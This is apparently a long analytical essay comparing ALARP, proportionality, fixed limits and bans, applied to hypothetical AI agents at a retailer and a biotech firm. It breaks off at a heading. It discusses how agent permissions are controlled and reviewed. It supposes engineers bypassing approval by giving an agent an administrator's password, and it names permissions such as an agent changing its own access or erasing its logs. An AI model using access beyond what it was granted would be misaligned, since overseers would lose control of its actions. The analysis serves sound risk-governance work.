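In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. In the Nimrod Review (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems handed over the safety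 case with about 40% of the hazards still open, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed it without reading the reports.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding about Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Serious problems persisted under formal compliance procedures because the system encouraged "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts. After an agent has run for a year without trouble, the retailer's staff could easily assume it is safe, as people did with the Nimrod, and copy the last record, change the date and sign it again.

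Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, easy to understand and written as far as possible by the people who run the equipment. Nuclear firms have since complained that theirs are too long. A one-page record helps, as long as the tests it relies on were actually carried out.

A signature also means little if the person can't refuse. A team leader whose boss has already promised customers a faster service will probably sign. The same problem can affect auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An AI company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. Desai also mentions a new service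 from the American accountants' body AICPA and the certification company AIUC, which combines a conventional audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests would suit the retailer's six-month record much better than a single audit.

Finally, the person who accepts the risk often doesn't bear it. The retailer's director signs the record, but its customers could lose their parcels or their privacy. The American military partly deals with this by requiring the users' representative to agree to the larger risks. CMS's guide is less consistent, because it tells the CIO to consider risks to individuals and other organisations but then describes the result as an estimate of how much harm will come to CMS. The retailer could require the agreement of its head of customer complaints, who at least hears from the people affected, and could publish the record along with its risk limits.

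### Whether records change decisions

The main argument for keeping records is that they let others challenge a decision. An auditor who reads that the retailer rejected a second approver at a ratio of 16 can ask where the 80% catch rate came from. If the retailer recorded only that the risk was "acceptable", the auditor would have nothing specific to question. Kierans and colleagues therefore want NIST's risk framework for AI to require companies to document their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them.

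There is little evidence that recording who accepts the remaining risk leads to safer decisions. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. Critics argue that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write and review. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that thorough documentation can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. That gives companies a reason to keep records, but an insurer may reward a well-written file whether or not it changed any decisions.

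The Nimrod files did not protect the 14 people on the aircraft, but they helped after the accident because Haddon-Cave could use them to establish who had left which hazards open. The Ministry of Defence then set up a new aviation safety authority and made named senior officers personally responsible for risks to life.

The retailer can test its own process with little effort by occasionally sending the director a request with a serious flaw, such as an untested backup, and seeing whether the director refuses it. It could also count how many real requests come back with changes. If the director signs the flawed requests, the retailer should treat its earlier approvals as unreviewed and look at them again.

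## The criticism that ALARP is too strict, and the reforms of 2025 and 2026

As agents become more useful, the gross disproportion test increasingly favours granting them access. Britain's nuclear industry has the opposite complaint, that ALARP keeps requiring more safety measures long after their benefit has become negligible. If the rule itself is at fault, a company that adopted it for agents could refuse useful permissions, or attach too many checks to them, for no good reason.

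In February 2025 the British government announced a taskforce to speed up nuclear projects without making them less safe. It later chose John Fingleton, an economist who used to run the Office of Fair Trading, to lead the taskforce. Fingleton (2025) concluded in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, partly because of how firms and regulators apply ALARP.

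### How the duty became a ratchet

Fingleton thinks that firms and inspectors have focused on "as low as" and neglected "reasonably practicable", so each reduction in risk becomes the starting point for the next.

ONR's dose figures are his clearest case. Its 2014 objective for people living near a nuclear site was 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures, and one transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. ONR meant the figure only to guide inspectors, but designers treated it as a target because ONR called it an objective and said it reflected modern standards. The nuclear inspectorate had also lowered its dose figures in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Operators who did better than required were therefore in effect setting a stricter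 target for the next plant.

Firms similarly came to treat good practice as compulsory, and some people mistakenly call it "regulatory" good practice. When a new plant goes beyond the old standard, inspectors and designers may expect the same of the next plant, even if the hazard is no greater.

Hitachi-GE had this problem when it sought British approval for a boiling water reactor of a proven type. The reactor's spent fuel pool was on the operating deck, as is normal for such reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives they raised included a second lifting system, a major redesign of the building, and a ramp that would have required a 230-metre structure and a new plan for the whole site. Some of these would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after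 an argument that took a great deal of time and money.

The same reactor also got high-efficiency filters on two of its ventilation exhausts. Fingleton calls them expensive and puts the benefit at one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert a year, the filters cut each person's dose by at most 0.0001 millisieverts a year. At ONR's 5% risk of death per sievert, that lowers each person's risk of death by at most 1 in 200 million a year. If 10,000 people lived close enough to get the full benefit, the filters would prevent one death every 20,000 years, a benefit worth about £113 a year at HSE's current value. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have had to spend only about £1,130 a year, so it could almost certainly have refused the filters under the existing test.

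According to Fingleton, firms would rather add a control than argue because they expect the control to cost less than the delay, and much of the industry faces too little competition to care strongly about the expense. Most of their ALARP arguments contain no cost-benefit analysis, so they have little to say when an inspector asks for more. One firm told the taskforce that it had passed up a cheaper method of modular construction partly because the regulator wouldn't have liked it, but the regulator said nobody had asked. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, pushed for less elaborate earthquake protection on a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

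Safety cases also grew longer because firms wanted approval at the first attempt and because successive layers of reviewers, particularly in defence, re-examined the same technical details. The documents were often more useful for satisfying a regulator than for running a plant.

Fingleton also objects that firms reduce risks one at a time. Each duty holder only has to deal with the hazards it controls, so nobody has a duty to notice when work at a dockyard makes operations at sea less safe. ONR also can't count the wider benefits of a power station. By Fingleton's estimate, one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon a year by displacing gas. He thinks the government should consider such benefits when it decides how much nuclear risk to tolerate.

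The taskforce didn't cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, and it took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. Its examples are good evidence that the ratchet exists, but they don't show how much of the cost of a British reactor is due to it.

### Recommendations 6 to 8

Recommendation 6 is that the government, not the regulators, should define the tolerability of nuclear risk. It should also direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there are "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The present duty has no such exemption. The taskforce considered a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP, but decided a presumption was enough.

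Under recommendation 7, regulators would review their numerical targets and bring them into line with international levels. They would also make clear that firms are responsible for identifying good practice and may look for it in other hazardous industries.

Recommendation 8 would change the legal test itself. New regulations would replace "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate", and six factors would determine whether a measure is proportionate:

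1. the nature of the hazard;
2. how likely it is to occur;
3. how much harm it could do, and to how many people;
4. the cost, time and difficulty of the measure;
5. any relevant policy guidance from the minister or the regulator;
6. whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, either completely or in part.

Judges already consider the first four. The fifth would give ministers some influence over what the law requires, and the sixth would let a firm argue that a precaution is excessive because it stops something worth doing. The taskforce gave no disproportion factor, so "proportionate" might mean a factor of 1, or a court might still expect a company to spend £2 to prevent £1 worth of deaths. But Fingleton wants HSE's guidance to err on the side of proportionality, whereas HSE's present policy is to err on the side of safety.

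The taskforce argued that the case law is inconsistent, especially since Lord Mance's remark in Baker, and that other countries don't use gross disproportion. The second point may be true of nuclear regulation, but Australia's general safety law uses that wording. The law firm Burges Salmon says recommendation 8 is "substantively identical" to the test it had proposed to the taskforce.

### What the government promised and what it has done

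Ministers accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and published their plans in March 2026 in the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). The document describes recommendation 8 in two ways. In the main text, the government promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in law so that nuclear employers know what it means. In an annex, it promises regulations to clarify the definition of proportionality, "having regard to" the taskforce's suggestions. The first promise could leave the 1949 test in place with a clearer explanation, while the second could replace it.

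In both places, the government also promises not to reduce the protection of workers and the public. That promise is hard to reconcile with a real change to the test. At a disproportion factor of 3, a firm must currently adopt a measure that costs twice the value of the harm it prevents. If the law made that measure optional, protection would fall unless firms spent the money on other measures that reduced risk at least as much.

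In response to recommendation 6, the government promised a panel of independent experts, who would also consider whether to direct ONR as Fingleton proposed. The government ruled out any change to the legal dose limits, the linear no-threshold model or HSE's general bands. It considers the bands sound but thinks the nuclear industry has come to interpret them too cautiously.

| Promise | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
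|---|---|---|
| Expert panel's findings on tolerability | June 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Consultation on the legal definition | Summer 2026 | Apparently not yet begun |
| Change in the law | End of 2026 | No sign of draft regulations |
| Revised assessment principles | December 2026 | Consultation closed on 18 September; final version awaited |

In late July, ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings, and said it would update its risk framework once it had them. Wangmo reports that on 30 September the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and that the promised clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. Despite the delay, ministers don't seem to have abandoned the policy, which has survived a change of prime minister.

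ONR could act without waiting for Parliament. Its June guidance, described in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (ONR, 2026), was meant to make safety cases practical tools for operators again. Its policy on good practice followed in September. The draft assessment principles raise several dose figures as well as the one for the public. For employees on a nuclear site who don't work with radiation, the figure rises from 0.1 to 0.5 millisieverts a year. ONR tells inspectors not to seek further improvements below these levels, provided the estimate of risk is credible. This would do much of what recommendation 6 was meant to do, although ONR's policy can't remove the legal duty.

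### The American proposal to drop ALARA

The United States may go further than Britain. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its rules but keep its existing dose limits for workers and the public. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) describes the replacement as a "graded approach", in which employers must take stricter precautions as workers' potential doses approach the limit. The proposal would also raise thresholds for public doses and radioactive releases, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), and some workers could receive higher doses in special circumstances.

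The case for the change resembles Fingleton's. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey calls ALARA "a fair idea" that in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures. Caffrey thinks "reasonable" is too ambiguous. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the commission is only removing that ambiguity. Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors, but thinks clearer rules would help companies designing smaller ones. Existing operators could keep their present programmes, according to *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026).

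Critics expect radiation doses to rise. Beyond Nuclear International's *Reframing radiation exposure as a "benefit"* (2026) objects that the NRC's draft analysis lists increased exposure of workers and the public as a benefit. Webb (2026), in *Radiation Protection*, argues that the evidence supports stricter standards, and reports that unions and health groups around the world are urging their governments not to follow the American example.

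The NRC replies that its limits are well below the doses associated with health effects. But the American Institute of Physics notes that the proposal keeps the linear no-threshold model, under which no dose is completely safe. The limit for American workers is 5,000 millirem (50 millisieverts) a year. At ONR's figure of 4% per sievert, a worker who received that dose every year would run a yearly risk of 1 in 500, twice the level HSE considers unacceptable. Actual doses are far lower, and ALARA is probably part of the reason. If the NRC still accepts the linear no-threshold model and wants to rely on limits alone, it ought to lower those limits.

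The proposal was apparently still not final in late November 2026. The public comment period ended on 31 August, after Nieh (2026) refused a senator's request to extend it.

### Whether the test or the culture is at fault

Fingleton's own evidence suggests that changing the test may not solve the problem. He writes that the British framework can be "highly effective if interpreted and implemented appropriately", and blames much of the excess on a culture that punishes failure without rewarding success. ONR accepted Hitachi-GE's fuel pool and the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved its £94 million, both under the existing law. The filters would almost certainly have failed the gross disproportion test if anyone had applied it. A firm that gives way because it fears delay would probably do the same under a proportionality test.

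The wording may still somewhat affect culture. An engineer who wants to refuse an inspector's suggestion is in a weaker position when the law requires gross disproportion and nobody has said how much that is. A definition with worked examples would help, and the government could provide one without lowering the standard.

Some safety professionals share the industry's complaint. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* describes ALARP as "pushed to its limit" in the industry and discusses the over-engineering of secondary risks. *Is workplace health safe in 2026?*, an opinion piece from the same organisation, expresses more concern about the government's drive for growth, which its writer fears could threaten HSE's existence.

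Lawyers and academics have criticised the reforms more directly. 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* points out that proportionality in nuclear law has traditionally been applied within a highly precautionary system. Using the word in a less cautious system could therefore change its effect. The barristers also warn that merging regulators could narrow the range of views behind a decision. In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (nuclear-news, 2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the reforms rest on assumption, downplay safety risks and never compare nuclear power with cheaper alternatives. They suspect that the cost of supporting Britain's submarine industry is a less visible motive. Their complaint about the missing comparison seems fair, since the taskforce was told to improve the delivery of nuclear power, not to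 ask whether Britain should build it. This matters more for the sixth factor than for the rest of the reform, because that factor would require a judge or inspector to assume that the activity is desirable.

*Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that ONR found in October that the industry was operating safely but had industrial safety shortfalls at Sellafield and needed closer supervision at other sites. Critics of the reforms can cite these problems as a reason not to relax the rules. Fingleton could reply that a company that spends less on reducing negligible radiation doses has more money for ordinary hazards such as falls and machinery.

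### Whether controls on agents would ratchet

At the retailer, the security team would act as the regulator. It takes the blame if the agent wipes the address column, but hardly anyone blames it for a long queue of corrections, so it has the same reason as a nuclear inspector to ask for one more check. The operations team might stop requesting permissions it assumes security would refuse, just as the nuclear firm never asked about building in modules.

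Good practice could accumulate too. After each publicised accident, the company might add an approval step or another AI reviewer, and the rule against reverse ALARP would make these hard to remove. More checks can also make people less safe, because approvers tire, and ten minor approvals could make them less careful with an important one.

Some tightening would still be justified. If a new model makes a quarter as many harmful changes for the same price, ALARP ought to require the retailer to switch to it. The mistake in the dose example was to lower the target because firms had achieved lower doses, without asking what a further reduction would cost or how much harm it would prevent. The retailer could avoid this mistake by keeping its tolerability limits fixed when the agent performs well, and by repeating the gross disproportion test for each proposed control.

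It should also record the harm its refusals cause. While corrections wait in the queue, parcels go to old addresses. Suppose withholding write access prevents £20,000 of harm a year to customers, but the longer queue causes them £15,000 of harm. The net benefit is then only £5,000, and with a cost of £300,000 the ratio of cost to benefit rises from 15 to 60. An ordinary incident log would omit the harm from the queue, because it records only what agents do wrong.

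A presumption like the one in recommendation 6 would suit harmless permissions. The retailer could approve access to one record at a time without a written argument, and focus on write access. But the presumption would have to end whenever the agent gained another permission, such as email.

### The database example under the rival rules

The table compares the rules using the earlier figures for write access. It treats plain proportionality as a disproportion factor of 1, its most lenient reading. The fixed limit is an invented £250,000 of expected harm a year, with no duty to reduce harm further once the limit is met. For every measure except the first approver, the comparison assumes that the first approver is already in place.

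| Harmful changes | Measure | Cost ÷ harm removed | Plain proportionality | Gross disproportion, factor 3 | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | First approver | 0.5 | Must adopt | Must adopt | May refuse |
| 1 in 10,000 | Narrower tool | 2 | May refuse | Must adopt | May refuse |
| 1 in 1,000 | First approver | 0.05 | Must adopt | Must adopt | Must adopt |
| 1 in 1,000 | Second approver | 0.4 | Must adopt | Must adopt | May refuse |
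| 1 in 1,000 | Withhold access | 1.5 | May refuse | Must adopt | May refuse |

Plain proportionality and gross disproportion lead to different decisions in two cases, the narrower tool and withholding access from the more dangerous agent. Both measures remove or shrink the permission, and they rank highest in the hierarchy of controls. Both rules require the human approvers shown here. The change of wording would therefore probably have little effect on checks that cost little relative to the harm they prevent, but it would make broad permissions easier to grant.

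The sixth factor would push further in that direction, because refusing a permission always prevents an activity that somebody wants. The £300,000 of lost usefulness is already a cost under the fourth factor, so including it under the sixth would count the same loss twice. The case for the sixth factor is stronger for a power station, where the public shares the benefit, than for an agent whose savings go mostly to the retailer. If a company did copy the six factors, it should limit the sixth to benefits for the people who bear the risk.

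A fixed limit has the worst result in the first row. The expected harm without an approver is £100,000 a year, which is under the limit, so the retailer doesn't have to do anything, even though a £40,000 approver would prevent £80,000 of that harm. The retailer may also have no financial reason to hire one. If it bears £20,000 of each £50,000 loss, the approver saves it only £32,000 a year, which is less than the salary. Its customers would suffer the other £48,000 of preventable harm.

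A stricter limit would fix that case but could cause the opposite problem. With one approver and the narrower tool, the safer agent still causes about £5,000 of expected harm a year. A limit of £1,000 would forbid that access, even though the access is worth £270,000 to the company. Limits are still valuable for rules that software can enforce, such as a cap of 500 records, because nobody has to argue about them each time. They work best with a duty to do better than the limit where that is cheap. The NRC wants to remove that duty from the American system.

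### The pressure to approve quickly

The opposite pressure, to approve quickly, is probably much stronger in software. A regulator can hold up a nuclear firm's project, and the firm often has little competition. The retailer's agent needs no regulator's approval, and the queue costs the company money every day. Switching on a permission takes minutes, while the filters and the ramp took months to design. Users of coding agents can also avoid approval requests by turning on automatic approval, whereas nuclear operators cannot opt out of inspection.

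Both problems could exist in the same company. The security team might take two months over a formal request for write access, while an impatient engineer gives the agent an administrator's password the same day. Adding another check to the formal process would then make the company less safe, because more people would bypass the process. The retailer could compare the permissions its agents actually use with those in its records. If many are unrecorded, it should make the formal process faster before making it stricter.

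## The criticism that ALARP is too lax, and the stricter rules proposed for AI

Other critics think ALARP is too lax because it lets a company decide, largely on its own figures, how much danger other people should live with. Some want stronger enforcement, and others prefer outright bans or a standard that ignores cost.

### Whose money and whose safety

*The practical value of a life* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2018) uses the example of a chemical factory to show why some risk decisions are so contentious. Workers and neighbours could lose their health or their lives, while the managers are seldom exposed and profit at almost no risk. If an accident happens and the risk was arguably ALARP, the managers should face no consequences. That tempts them to take risks, so the authorities have to restrain them.

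Ale and colleagues also criticise the price that cost-benefit analysis puts on a death. The British figure is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. But the factory's neighbours never agreed to trade their safety for money. Ale and colleagues compare the situation to a protection racket, because someone plans to increase the neighbours' risk and asks what they would pay to keep the increase small. The retailer would be doing the same if it asked customers what they would pay to avoid having their addresses leaked. Asking how much they would want to be paid to accept the risk would be fairer, and it usually produces a higher figure.

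HSE answers that ALARP doesn't simply balance costs against benefits, because it starts from a presumption that the company will adopt the safety measure. That is a good reply to the charge that ALARP gives profit and safety equal weight, but the company itself still weighs the costs against the benefits.

Ale, Hartford and Slater (2021) argue in *Prevention, precaution and resilience* that cost-benefit calculations are likely to make risking lives acceptable, because lives turn out to be cheap. In 2000 a fireworks store in the Dutch city of Enschede exploded, killing 22 people and causing about €500 million of damage. Valuing each life at €3 million would add only €66 million to that total. The business had been sold two years earlier for €1.2 million, so the city could have bought and closed it for about €55,000 per life saved.

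These figures don't quite support their conclusion. Spending €1.2 million to avoid a €500 million loss passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if the chance of an explosion is above about 1 in 420, or above about 1 in 4,200 with a disproportion factor of 10. With that factor, a fireworks store in a densely populated district might well have failed the test if it hadn't spent the money. Ale and colleagues acknowledge that the question of cost per life saved never arose, so the main problem at Enschede was that nobody did the calculation.

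Financial self-interest may not prompt a company to do it either. Ale and colleagues point out that Union Carbide was worth much more when it merged with Dow Chemical in 2001 than in 1984, the year of the disaster at its Bhopal plant. They would add a "right to be safeguarded", under which an action that might affect other people is right only if they have given fully informed consent. That rule would prohibit most driving if it were applied to everything, but the retailer could follow it fairly cheaply by telling customers that an agent edits their records and letting them ask for a person instead.

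### Who decides what is reasonable

The engineer Robert Melchers questioned ALARP in a 2001 review on grounds that included representativeness, morality and practicality. Representativeness is a serious problem for any rule based on practicability, because the people who know most about what is practicable usually work for the company or its suppliers.

ALARP's wording sets few definite requirements that outsiders can hold the company to. In 2018, Ale and colleagues complained that the case law doesn't define "disproportional" or specify how to measure cost or risk. They concluded that no law of nature determines which risks are acceptable, so unprecedented cases need a political debate.

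Industry can also weaken the standard. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino cite a January 2023 report that Google would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to avoid losing out to OpenAI. If good practice means whatever the largest companies do, the standard can loosen whenever they are in a hurry, whereas the ratchet in nuclear power tightens it.

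In Britain, HSE consults stakeholders before deciding what counts as good practice, and a court can disregard a code that an industry has lobbied to weaken. These safeguards answer the criticism fairly well for factories, but nobody yet does HSE's job for AI agents. At the retailer, the operations team that wants the permission also estimates how much it is worth. The company could at least have its finance department make that estimate and its security team test how many errors the approver catches.

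### A rule without an inspector

HSE inspectors judge whether a risk is ALARP when they assess safety cases or enforce the law. The reverse burden of proof matters only if somebody can take the company to court. A retailer that adopts ALARP voluntarily faces neither check, so it could write down a disproportion factor of 10 and never apply it.

Auditors, insurers and large customers can partly replace the inspector, for example by making the ALARP record a condition of a contract. But none of them can prosecute, and the company pays some of them. The objection is therefore largely right about voluntary ALARP, though it applies to stricter rules too. An order to reduce risk as far as possible is even harder to inspect than ALARP, because nobody can say when the company has finished. A ban on a particular permission is much easier to inspect, since an auditor can read the list of permissions.

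### When the possible loss has no limit

Suppose a biotechnology company's agent plans experiments, and a scientist approves each order of custom DNA and each run in the automated laboratory. The agent asks to place orders and start runs without approval, which would save the company £2 million a year. Nearly all its orders would be harmless, but a mistake or a malicious user could lead to a pathogen that starts a pandemic.

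Under the gross disproportion test, the company may drop the scientist's approval only if:

cost of keeping the approval > disproportion factor × reduction in probability × size of the loss

If the loss is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any reduction in probability, and no cost can exceed it. The company must keep the scientist, add more, and finally withdraw the agent's access altogether, because even a hundred scientists could miss something. The retailer would have to refuse its agent too if there were a one-in-a-trillion chance that a customer database could contribute to the end of civilisation.

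The test also can no longer compare safeguards. Cutting the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 has the same infinite value as cutting it from 1 in a billion to 1 in 2 billion. And if the agent might have helped stop some other pandemic, refusing the permission also carries a chance of infinite loss, so both choices fail the test.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* proposes that ALARP eases the problem of infinite severity. Set out in steps, the argument seems to be:

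1. Risk combines probability and severity, so even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe looks like an infinite risk.
2. ALARP asks whether further risk reduction is worth its cost, and doesn't require the risk to be zero.
3. At some point, limiting the risk further becomes grossly disproportionate to the improvement gained.
4. The person responsible for the risk may then choose to deploy the system regardless.

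The second step is useful when the loss is enormous but finite, because a company can often judge an additional safeguard more easily than the whole risk. But the third step fails if the loss is infinite, since any improvement then has infinite value. The argument needs an extra assumption, and there are at least three candidates.

The company could put a finite figure on the loss. At HSE's current value, a pandemic that kills 10 million people would cost about £22.6 trillion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must keep the scientist if doing so lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic by more than about 1 in 113 million. The test then gives an answer, but it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is below that level would take about 340 million years of work without a pandemic.

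Alternatively, the company could ignore very small probabilities. The English courts do something similar when they require the prosecution to prove a risk that is more than trivial or fanciful. That would avoid the problem, but only by excluding risks below the cut-off from the gross disproportion test.

Instead of multiplying, the company could rely on good practice, which is the basis for most ALARP decisions. That is sensible for familiar hazards, but there is little established practice for an agent that can order and handle DNA unsupervised.

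The argument therefore fails when the loss is unlimited, and a hard upper limit is needed. British practice already has one in the unacceptable band. For agents, the limit would work better as a restriction on access than as a maximum probability. For example, a rule could forbid agents to order or handle genetic material without a person's approval. Someone still has to decide which permissions are dangerous enough to restrict, because a rule against any chance of catastrophe would cover every permission. A reasonable criterion is whether a specialist can describe a plausible route from the permission to the catastrophe. The DNA orders would meet this criterion, but the address corrections wouldn't.

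Some losses are finite but irreversible, and ALARP can undervalue preventing these as well. In 2021, Ale and colleagues contrasted precaution, which prevents an accident, with plans to recover afterwards. The organisation that creates the risk usually pays for precaution, while the rest of society often pays for recovery, so a company that counts only its own costs will prefer recovery. Recovery may be enough for an overwritten address column, but it can't undo a customer data leak or a death. Ale and colleagues think the choice is especially difficult for AI systems that learn, because nobody can predict what they will encounter or guarantee what they will learn from it. Refusing a permission is reversible, since the company can grant it next year when the evidence is better. The company should therefore not treat a backup or an insurance policy as reducing a harm that neither can undo.

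### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than ALARP to a rule that ignores cost. The European Commission's 2021 draft required providers of high-risk AI systems to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. European law on medical devices used the same phrase, and in 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard in which it meant something like ALARP. Under a later clarification to the standard, firms in Europe had to reduce every risk without regard to economic considerations.

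Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that, as a result, the bodies that certify medical devices were unsure where firms should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients who wanted to consider costs to do so in a separate document, so firms were in effect still weighing costs, but less openly.

They expected the same to happen with AI, because a company could always take one more measure. They thought companies would in practice stop at the "state of the art", which technical standards would largely define. The bodies that write those standards are dominated by industry insiders and have little experience of fundamental rights. The strict wording would therefore hide a value judgement about how much risk society should bear.

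Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which added reasonableness and the weighing of benefits. They suggested ALARP as a possible compromise, because it is openly precautionary and its sliding scale of disproportion suits unlikely but very serious AI harms. The scale works as long as somebody can put a limit on the harm. They also wanted regulators and the people affected to help decide what is reasonable, because ALARP would otherwise leave that judgement to the companies.

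The final text, published in the European Commission's *Article 9* with amendments up to July 2026, combines several of the drafts:

- Providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- The duty covers only risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information.
- Providers must eliminate or reduce those risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible".
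- Where appropriate, they must add controls for risks that they can't eliminate.
- The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

Read literally, "technically feasible" requires any design change that engineers know how to make, whatever it costs. Suppose the retailer could test every correction on a full copy of the database first. This would cost £200,000 a year and prevent £4,000 of the £5,000 of harm that remains after the narrower tool and the approver. The cost is 50 times the benefit, so the retailer may refuse under ALARP even at a factor of 10, but the literal reading would require it to build the test copy.

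The article can also be read less strictly. Besides using the word "reasonably", it calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures, and legal scholars disagree about whether it allows cost-benefit analysis. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers a framework for applying the Act's controls in proportion to different risk scenarios, which would bring the Act closer to ALARP.

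The final text of Article 9 meets part of Fraser and Bello y Villarino's criticism. It drops "as far as possible", a phrase with a history in medical devices, and so no longer demands the impossible. But it also leaves out the Parliament's proposals that the remaining risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable and that experts and outside stakeholders be involved where relevant. The article mentions neither cost nor benefit and doesn't specify who judges what is acceptable, so much of the value judgement is still hidden.

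Technical standards will probably settle much of this. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a company that follows the official standards will be presumed to comply, and that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly to give the standards committee time to publish those standards. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028.

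The retailer's agent doesn't seem to fall into any of these categories, so Article 9 probably wouldn't apply to it. Like least privilege, the article takes a system's purpose as given. If the purpose is to change records, the provider must make the changes safer but doesn't have to consider whether drafting corrections would be enough.

### Flat prohibitions

The AI Act also bans some uses of AI outright, and the first bans have applied since February 2025. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes two more, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company can't keep such a system by showing that removing it would be disproportionately expensive.

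These bans apply to types of system and use, but a company could also ban types of permission, such as those that let an agent change its own access, erase its logs or handle genetic material unsupervised. Fischhoff, in *Acceptable Risk*, explains why fixed limits appeal to regulators. They settle the value questions when they set the standard, and technical staff can then check compliance without making a political or ethical decision in each case. Unlike the gross disproportion test, a ban also doesn't weaken as the agent becomes more profitable.

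The main drawback of bans is that they are blunt. A ban on deleting backups would stop an agent whose job is to clear out expired ones. A list of bans may also miss a dangerous combination of two permissions that are each allowed. And bans require no safeguards for permissions that aren't on the list, so a company that relied only on bans could let its agent rewrite customers' addresses without an approver or a cap. Bans work best when the list is short and another rule covers everything else.

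### The missing numbers in company frameworks

AI companies have their own rules for their most advanced models. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines five sets of these rules, published between December 2023 and March 2025 by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that focuses on the danger of superintelligent AI, though the views are their own. OpenAI has since replaced the version they reviewed.

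Collman and colleagues found that none of the five companies gave a figure for the residual risk it would accept, or described a process for estimating probabilities. The companies list dangers they can foresee in their frameworks, and test for those. But several companies treat the test results in their frameworks as an upper limit on what a model can do, when a test shows only a lower limit. Anthropic acknowledged in its framework that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because the danger wasn't well enough understood. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood risk should be given an estimate with wide uncertainty rather than left out.

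The stricter rules proposed for AI would require each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests and the residual risk it accepts, and to explain how it arrived at them. The company would also have to halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds the expected benefits. Under ALARP, by contrast, a company judges safeguards one at a time, so it could adopt every safeguard that is worth its cost and still have a total risk that nobody should run. In the British scheme, only the unacceptable band prevents this.

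The retailer's record of acceptance would fail their standard because it contains no estimate for an attack through an unknown software flaw. Suppose such an attack would cost customers £10 million and the retailer guesses that the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000. That adds £10,000 a year to the £5,000 of known harm, so the ratio for withholding access falls from 54 to 18. At a factor of 10, the retailer would have to withhold access if it guessed a yearly chance above about 1 in 450.

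A guess like this shows how much depends on the unknown, but a company could manipulate it. The retailer, for example, would have a strong reason to choose 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 400. For catastrophic permissions, the decision would rest entirely on the guess. Collman and colleagues accept that the first numbers may be guesses, and argue that publishing them lets other people criticise them. That is a good reason for companies to publish estimates, but not for basing the decision to go ahead on the estimates alone.

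### Two agents under six rules

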